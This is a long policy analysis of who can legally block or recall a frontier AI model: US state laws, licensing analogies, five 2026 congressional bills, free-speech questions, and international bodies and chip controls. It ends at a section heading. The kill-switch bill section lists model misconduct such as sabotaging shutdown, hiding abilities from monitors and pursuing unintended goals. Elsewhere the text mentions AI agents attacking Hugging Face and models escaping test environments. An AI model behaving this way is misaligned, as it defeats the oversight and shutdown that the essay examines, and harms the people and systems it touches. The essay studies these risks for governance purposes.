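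One constitutional argument is that a state may not unduly burden commerce between states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, though the law mostly affected farmers in other states. A law does not become unconstitutional just because companies change their national practices to sell in a large state.

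Companies have a better argument under the First Amendment, because the laws compel them to publish their views on risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California could argue that security practices and test results are much more factual than opinions about hate speech. The duty to follow the programme regulates what a company does, so it might survive even if a court struck down some of the publication rules.

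The lawsuits so far have concerned other state laws. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. No federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 seems to be public.

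The federal government may be able to weaken SB 53 through its own contracts, without winning in court. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A chief executive who wanted to refuse a Pentagon demand could otherwise have argued that California law required the company to keep the safeguards in its programme, but could no longer argue this once the company had signed a contract requiring it to remove them.

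## Licensing and proposed emergency powers to block a model

No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases a frontier model. Several proposals in Congress would either require developers to apply for approval first or create an emergency power to block a dangerous model. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Who has to prove what

Licensing shifts the burden of proof from officials to the company. Suppose testers disagree about whether a new model could help an amateur shut down a city's water supply. Without a licensing requirement, the company can release the model unless officials show that the danger is real. If a licence is required, the model stays off the market until the company shows that it is safe enough. The company can therefore release the model while the evidence is unclear or still being assessed only if no licence is required.

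There is no agreed method for proving that a frontier model is safe, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. A strict licensing authority might approve almost nothing, while one that had to prove danger before blocking a model might never block any.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before American airlines can fly it. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees. In October 2018, a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. In December, FAA staff estimated that the flaw, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had told pilots how to respond, and it left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on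 new software.

A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the EU did so on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head still said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump to vouch for the plane. The FAA issued an emergency order on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways. The order took effect immediately, without a judge's approval. The FAA lifted it 20 months later, after Boeing had redesigned the software and the agency had decided on new pilot training.

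Boeing had to show that the 737 MAX was safe before the FAA approved it in 2017, but afterwards the agency acted as if it needed proof of danger to withdraw the plane from service. The grounding put the burden of proof back on Boeing. Under a licensing system for AI, a regulator might well check a model rigorously before release but be much more reluctant to withdraw it once customers depend on it. A regulator that relied on the developer's own testers could also approve a model it did not fully understand.

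### Cruise's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. It said the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that stopped before the dragging, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown them everything. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that the company's staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging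 aloud.

The suspension applied only in California and let Cruise continue testing with a human driver on board. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

The DMV stopped the cars without first having to win a court case. The permit also gave it grounds to act other than a technical fault, because a permit holder has to be candid with the agency that issues the permit. An AI developer that left a bad test result out of a report to California would risk a penalty under SB 53, but the state would have no permit to take away.

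The comparison has limits. Regulators can compare crashes with miles driven, but they have no similar record for judging whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Waiting for such a record would mean acting only after catastrophes had happened.

### China's filing rules

China already controls which chatbots reach its public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

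The company tests its model and submits the results to the provincial branch of the CAC, which can run its own tests before passing the case to the national office. Technical guidance from February 2024 set some of the pass marks:

- On a sample from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable.
- The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that it was supposed to refuse.
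- It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions that it was supposed to answer.

Filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) works as an approval, because companies wait for the CAC to accept the filing before they launch. An official who doubts a model can therefore block it by leaving the filing open, without formally prohibiting it. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after clearing the process. The CAC counted 302 services that had completed filing by the end of 2024.

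The assessment mainly covers what a chatbot tells people. Banned content includes calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and false information, and providers must uphold "core socialist values". The measures exempt research and internal deployment if the company does not offer the service to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a model with dangerous hacking abilities internally without filing it under these rules. Opponents of licensing can fairly cite China to show how a government may use an approval process for political control, although the content rules cause that problem more than the approval step does.

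### Five American proposals

Members of the House of Representatives introduced two of the American bills on 23 July 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Roll Call's report on it, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), mentions the June export-control order and the Hugging Face breach as background. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925.

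Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of the terms in September, when the senators had published no text. Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, and describe their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

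| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A listed incident that has already happened outside testing | Officials judge a model unsafe; standard unsettled in September | Near-term risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | Lack of approval, or a prohibited capability |
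| Deciding authority | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal government; details unsettled | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Internal deployment | Yes | Only if the company also offers the system to others | Not public | Covers "use" as well as release; exact reach not public | Yes, because it also restricts development |
| Court review | After a final order; some constitutional claims earlier | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | Company can challenge a block in federal court | Judge decides before any order | No details in the sponsors' summary |
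| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day for defying an order | Not public | Not public | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| Effect on state law | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No clause overriding it | Would override state AI laws | Would override some state laws | No details in the sponsors' summary |

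#### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip both steps if the danger was too imminent to allow them. A provisional order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of receiving the request. The Secretary would have to show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supported the order, although the hearing officer could be someone the Secretary had chosen.

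A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department had already published relevant methods. A Secretary who wanted fewer constraints would therefore have a reason not to publish any.

An order could be narrower than a full shutdown, for example by excluding certain users or applying only until the company added a specified safeguard. It would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade it by releasing a lightly altered copy. It would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the company break it, which could include a cloud provider.

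The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Commerce Secretary could still improvise another order under export law by giving a reason other than catastrophe, as Commerce did in its June letter, which relied on the risk of military-intelligence use. The company would then have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

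The Secretary would get much of the evidence from outsiders. The largest developers would have to hire licensed evaluators, who would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no harm, while the Secretary could act only on risks of very large events. Commerce might therefore learn that a model had escaped a test environment and still lack grounds to stop it.

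#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop their systems, cut off particular users and shut a model down completely. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order such measures once a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
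2. A model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. A model conceals an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
4. A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of the four is very broad. Read literally, it could cover an agent that misunderstood an instruction and deleted the wrong files, though the response would have to be proportionate. None of them counts if it happens during "structured testing".

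The bill might not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) observes. The breach began in an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The government could argue that an agent attacking another company's live systems is no longer part of an internal test, but it would also have to show that the company offered the system to outsiders.

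The revenue test creates another gap. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, so a new model would not qualify in the year it launches. Homeland Security could close this gap by treating a family of models as one technology, or by revising the definition, which the bill requires it to update every year. According to an article carried by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect models whose weights anyone can download.

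#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders and Casar bill is the only one of the five built around licensing. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new department wrote rules. Developers would then need approval before deployment, and the department could order a dangerous system to be removed from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

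Superintelligence itself would be illegal. The sponsors' summary defines it partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. An unsympathetic official might say that some existing models already qualify. On that reading, the ban would cover products that millions of people use, although the sponsors present it as applying to a future technology.

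### A model that can hack but has caused no damage

Testers might find that a model already on sale can write working attacks on the control systems of power stations, even though nobody has used it to cause damage.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it easiest for regulators to act. If the model fell within the bill's technical limits, the company would have had to satisfy the department before launching it. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which the sponsors say include the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, so it would not have to wait for an attack before acting.

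The Commerce Secretary could probably issue a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary would need a preliminary basis for believing that the model created a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Evidence that the model could attack one small plant might not be enough. The Secretary would have to defend that judgement at the hearing. To overturn a final order, the company would have to persuade a court that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

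The company might reply, as Anthropic did in June, that rival models could do the same. The bill covers help with cyber weapons only if the help is "not publicly available", which seems to favour the company. But its separate exemption for public information applies only when the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A court would have to decide whether a hacking ability that several chatbots share counts as publicly available.

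Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prove a similar scale of risk to a federal judge in Washington to take the model offline, and its developer could keep selling it until the judge ruled. The draft covers three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and models escaping their developers' control.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not allow an emergency order on these facts, because a dangerous ability alone does not count as an incident. It would allow one if the model had hidden the ability from a monitoring system outside testing. CISA could also write rules requiring companies to be ready to restrict a model when there was credible evidence that an incident might happen, but an emergency order would still require an incident to have occurred.

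The Senate draft is the hardest to predict. It would let the government block models it judged unsafe, but Cruz has said the talks are about biological or nuclear threats. If the final text is that narrow, it might not cover a model that is dangerous only because it can hack.

### Orders from an agency or from a court

The main argument for letting an agency decide is speed, because a model can do harm within hours. Some of the evidence may also be secret, and officials with technical staff should understand it better than a judge who has just learned of the model. Waiting may also do far more harm than a few lost days of sales.

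Letting regulators block a model without going to court would save less time than it seems. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it can last up to 14 days. They can also read secret evidence in private. Court review would slow the government down mainly when its evidence was weak, which is part of the reason for requiring it.

Officials may also misuse a power to act quickly. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee who could block a company that had annoyed the president and leave its competitor alone. The Secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security and would have to consult that official, but would not need the official's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's jobs, which include writing rules, licensing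 evaluators and reviewing incident reports, and criticises how little the bill does to set it up.

As safeguards, the bill would require the Secretary to send every emergency order to Congress within three days and to publish final orders, with redactions. But the Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders, and courts could not review them until final orders replaced them, except for a limited class of constitutional claims. Under this bill, a shutdown as long as the 19 days Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline could begin and end without a judge considering the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act is better on this point because a company could challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit as soon as it received one.

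Anthropic's draft has the opposite problem. It protects companies well, including Anthropic, but a cautious judge might refuse to act against a danger that had not yet caused any known harm. Commerce would have to show that the harm was close, and for a new kind of model the best evidence might be a few test results that experts interpret differently.

Surveillance law offers a reasonable compromise. In an emergency, the US attorney general can start national-security surveillance without a court order but must apply to a special court within seven days. Congress could similarly let the Commerce Department stop a model immediately, with the order lapsing unless a judge confirmed it within a week. The government could still act quickly, but it would have to prove its case before the product lost most of its commercial life.

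### Whether blocking a model restrains speech

A company could argue that an order blocking its model is a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before anyone hears it. American courts are much more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties imposed after the speech. The company could base its argument on its own expression in designing the model, the answers the model gives, or users' right to receive information.

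The best precedent for developers is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the code was expression and the licensing system an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and the rules did not guarantee prompt court review. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never issued a new one because the government loosened the rules. The comparison is also imperfect because nobody can read model weights to learn ideas from them, as programmers do with source code.

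*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) helps the government more. Another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did. An order against a model that can hack into power stations has a similar justification.

Whether a model's answers are protected speech is less settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Users have a separate interest, since many ask models about politics, medicine or law, and a complete shutdown would stop those conversations. But in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a law that would close TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that free-speech rules applied and still accepted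 the government's concern about data collection, which was unrelated to what people said on the app.

A narrow order based on a model's hacking ability would therefore have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, while one prompted by its political answers would have very little. The procedure for issuing the order could also matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to go to court quickly and prove its case there. If judges applied that rule to AI models, Anthropic's draft would probably pass, but the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary review would be hard to defend.

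The FRONTIER Act's exception for constitutional claims might not help a company that the government had singled out. The exception preserves claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A company claiming that the government had used a valid power to retaliate against it would be making a different argument. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the Act.

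### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Donald Trump remains president, so a bill he vetoes would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in AI legislation from both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January.

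As of 26 November, the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the session ends. If he does not get one, he will be in a stronger position to seek it next year, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking leadership post on 18 November.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The House had referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The main dispute is over state laws. The bill would stop California, New York and Illinois from imposing many of the requirements in their new AI laws. Chip Roy, a Republican, called such pre-emption a "non-starter" when discussing an earlier draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter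 state laws stand, but the revised text had not appeared a week later. Broadband Breakfast asked whether Obernolte would keep supporting the bill if Democrats adopted her version.

The Senate negotiators have not introduced a bill. Thune and Cruz will lose their majority posts in January, which will give Klobuchar's party more influence over the text. She has insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Anthropic's draft was still private when Baker Botts described it on 5 November, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

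The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was still in committee in November. It faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Trump will still resist broad federal oversight after that Congress ends. But the idea has gained some support, including from Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, who has built on it in his own framework. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the act, reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist.

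The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an older U.S. Senate bill that Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI. It has not become law either.

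## What international bodies can and cannot order

The European Union is currently the only international body that can order an AI company to stop a release, because its institutions can bind companies directly. Of the others, the UN Security Council comes closest, because it can require governments to act against a company. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and they include the United States and China, where most leading developers are based.

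### Bodies that study, discuss and test

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) explains. Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's task is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The panel works from existing research, and nothing in that task entitles it to test an unreleased model or demand a company's records. The resolution covers only non-military uses, according to TelecomLive's *UN Resolution on AI Governance*.

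The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, said that regulators need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). It also found that more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, and that hardly anyone tests whether they work (WAM, *AI moving faster than governments can keep up*, 2026). A national regulator could cite such findings to justify an order, which is probably the most the panel can contribute to one.

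The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, and governments, companies, academics and campaigners spent two days discussing how to regulate AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said beforehand that the world lacked the right governance tools, national or international, according to allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*.

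The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone further and written a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect once five states have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or others use AI. They must apply its rules to their own use of AI, but may choose other "appropriate measures" for private companies. The treaty excludes national defence and does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security.

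Article 16 comes closest to a power over releases. It requires each government to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but the government makes that decision itself. A conference of the member states can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot shut down a product.

The international network of AI safety institutes is an informal group that runs joint tests and compares methods. It began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, and has since dropped "safety" from its name in favour of measurement and evaluation. Any power to act on the results comes from each member's own law. The EU's AI Office has statutory powers it can use when a result is worrying, while the UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation.

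### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty normally binds the states that join it, and it reaches companies through national law. Suppose the United States signed a treaty against releasing models that help people make biological weapons. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and Congress would then usually have to pass a statute telling companies what to do, setting penalties and choosing an agency to enforce them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to make Texas comply with an international court's judgment because Congress had not made the treaty obligation part of domestic law. If Congress never passed the AI statute, the United States would violate the treaty, but a chief executive could still lawfully release such a model.

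States can create an international body with direct power over companies. The International Seabed Authority signs contracts with companies that explore the deep seabed for minerals, and its council can issue emergency orders suspending their work to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. But the United States never joined the treaty that created the authority, and in 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the US government rather than the authority for permission to mine. An AI authority without American membership would have an even larger gap in its coverage.

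### A Security Council order, from vote to enforcement

Suppose testers find that an American company's next model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The chief executive plans to release it anyway, and the US government does not intervene. France asks the Security Council to act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to impose binding measures.

1. The Council first has to find that the model threatens international peace. It has wide discretion here, and in 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in Africa such a threat.
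2. At least nine of the 15 members must then vote for the measure, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) may vote against it. The United States could veto the resolution to protect its own company, which would end the matter.
3. If the resolution passes, every UN member must carry it out. The Council can name a particular company, much as its al-Qaeda sanctions list names individuals and organisations, but the legal duty falls on governments.
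4. Each government then needs a domestic power to enforce the measure. The US president could use the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, which mainly covers dealings with foreign countries and their nationals. He could probably cut off foreign customers but might need another statute to stop sales to Americans.
5. A government may still refuse. In 1971 Congress allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia despite Council sanctions, and a federal appeals court held that it could do so even though this broke the country's treaty obligations.

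Courts can also interrupt the fourth step. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's highest court annulled the European measure that froze a Saudi businessman's assets under a UN Security Council listing, because he had not been given a proper chance to defend himself. An AI company that learned of the order only when it took effect would make the same complaint.

The UN Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it imposed broad duties on every state to stop terrorist financing. A developer whose home country has no veto, and which no permanent member is willing to protect, would therefore have more reason to worry than OpenAI or DeepSeek.

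### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, addressed the Council on 23 September 2026. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Amodei wanted states to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons and to agree on how to test, evaluate and verify models. He also asked for an international system for reporting serious incidents.

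Amodei wanted "narrow" agreements that every state could support. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make its releases safe, but that the risks were "ultimately bigger than any one company". None of his reported requests would let an international body stop a particular release. The ban on biological weapons would add little without inspections, because a 1972 treaty already prohibits them however they are made. That treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after joining it.

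Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. But he thought the biggest danger was the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies and countries, and he defended open models as a remedy. A body with the power to block releases could increase that concentration if its rules were too expensive for smaller developers to follow.

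France called for an international regulatory framework, and China for stronger regulation and emergency-response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reported. The Council does not seem to have passed a resolution restricting a model since then, and it is unlikely to, given the American position.

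### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through the UN. They held their first AI dialogue just before Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After the summit, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though Washington wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

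US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

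The channel also depends on companies telling their governments what has gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, said each country would first need to require major developers to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the United States, state reporting laws define incidents narrowly, and in late November companies were still working out what the federal government expected. An executive who kept quiet about an escaped model could leave both governments unaware of it.

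Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding resembles Amodei's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, but it is narrower, because an autonomous drone could kill people without starting a "major" operation. Anthropic could usefully cite the understanding in support of its position, but it gives the company no contractual right.

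Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He had rejected international regulation in September, so even this vague promise is a change. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So far, the talks have not given either government any power over the other's companies.

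### What nuclear inspectors can do

In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The IAEA itself can carry out inspections, but it has no power comparable to restricting deployment.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. Inspectors count the material, check it against the state's records, take samples and install cameras and seals. If a state has accepted an "additional protocol", inspectors can visit more places, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material. These rights cover privately run plants too, but come from the agreement with the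 state.

IAEA inspectors who find a breach report it to the agency's director general, who informs its 35-country Board of Governors. The board can tell the state to comply, and it can withdraw technical assistance and suspend the state's membership privileges. It also reports the breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes the move. The IAEA cannot close a reactor or fine its operator.

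In North Korea, inspection worked much better than enforcement. IAEA inspectors found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium was inconsistent. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, and the IAEA's board reported the refusal to the Security Council, which urged the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme only after that test.

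An AI inspectorate could count chips and visit large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Learning what the chips were computing would be harder. Even if the inspectorate could learn this, it would need a government willing to act on its report before the company released the model.

### Two proposals for an international agreement

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's regulators enforced minimum safety standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' aviation oversight. Members would pass laws banning imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries and exports of specialised chips to them. The organisation could not stop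 a company from releasing an AI system, but a government that allowed a reckless release would risk losing its certificate, which would expose all its AI companies to these trade bans.

This puts pressure on national governments, which can give the order. However, few countries could afford to cut off American AI or Chinese manufactured goods. Supporters can reply that the main AI powers would join first because they want to keep dangerous systems out of other hands, and that the scheme leaves regulation to each national government. That motive gives Washington and Beijing a plausible reason to impose standards on everyone else, but a weaker reason to accept outside audits themselves.

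The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, made a much stricter proposal. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Existing models could stay in use, but companies could not legally train new frontier models, so their chief executives would have none to release.

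To verify the ban, members would track AI chips and move any cluster larger than the equivalent of about 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would also use intelligence agencies and protect whistleblowers.

The main technical difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a secret project might eventually succeed below the limit. To close this gap, the proposal would also restrict research that makes such training easier. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop new ideas, and inspectors would find their work far harder to detect than a data centre. Governments would also have to police scientific research, at home and abroad, to an extent that few democracies would accept unless they were already convinced the danger was extreme.

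### Conditions on chips, computing and market access

A state that controls something foreign developers need can impose conditions on them without a treaty. The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American tools or software. In 2020 it used that authority to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. The Netherlands has similar leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

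Governments have mostly used chip export controls to slow a rival, but they could also demand safety measures in return for a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that tied some large chip exports to security standards at foreign data centres. The Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply. A future rule could require a foreign developer to let outsiders test its models as a condition of getting more chips.

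The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies applies the same approach to rented computing. Trump has also said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he did this, foreign governments would lose a possible way to put pressure on those companies, since a host country can regulate a data centre on its territory or cut off its power.

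Countries without important chip or cloud companies can still restrict an AI company's access to their customers. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within days of one another in January without waiting for an international decision. A small country acting alone gives a chief executive little reason to change a global product, but the lost sales can matter when several countries act together.

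Chip controls are a poor way to stop a release planned for next week, because the developer has already trained the model and has the computers to run it. They also give a foreign company a reason to find other suppliers. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence, as they tried to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, but Washington can demand less in return for a licence as they catch up.

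## What regulators cannot see, recall or replace

A regulator with ample legal power can still fail to stop a dangerous model. It may learn of the danger months late, or only after the developer has published the weights. In both 2026 incidents below, governments found out only because a company told them.

### Two incidents, date by date

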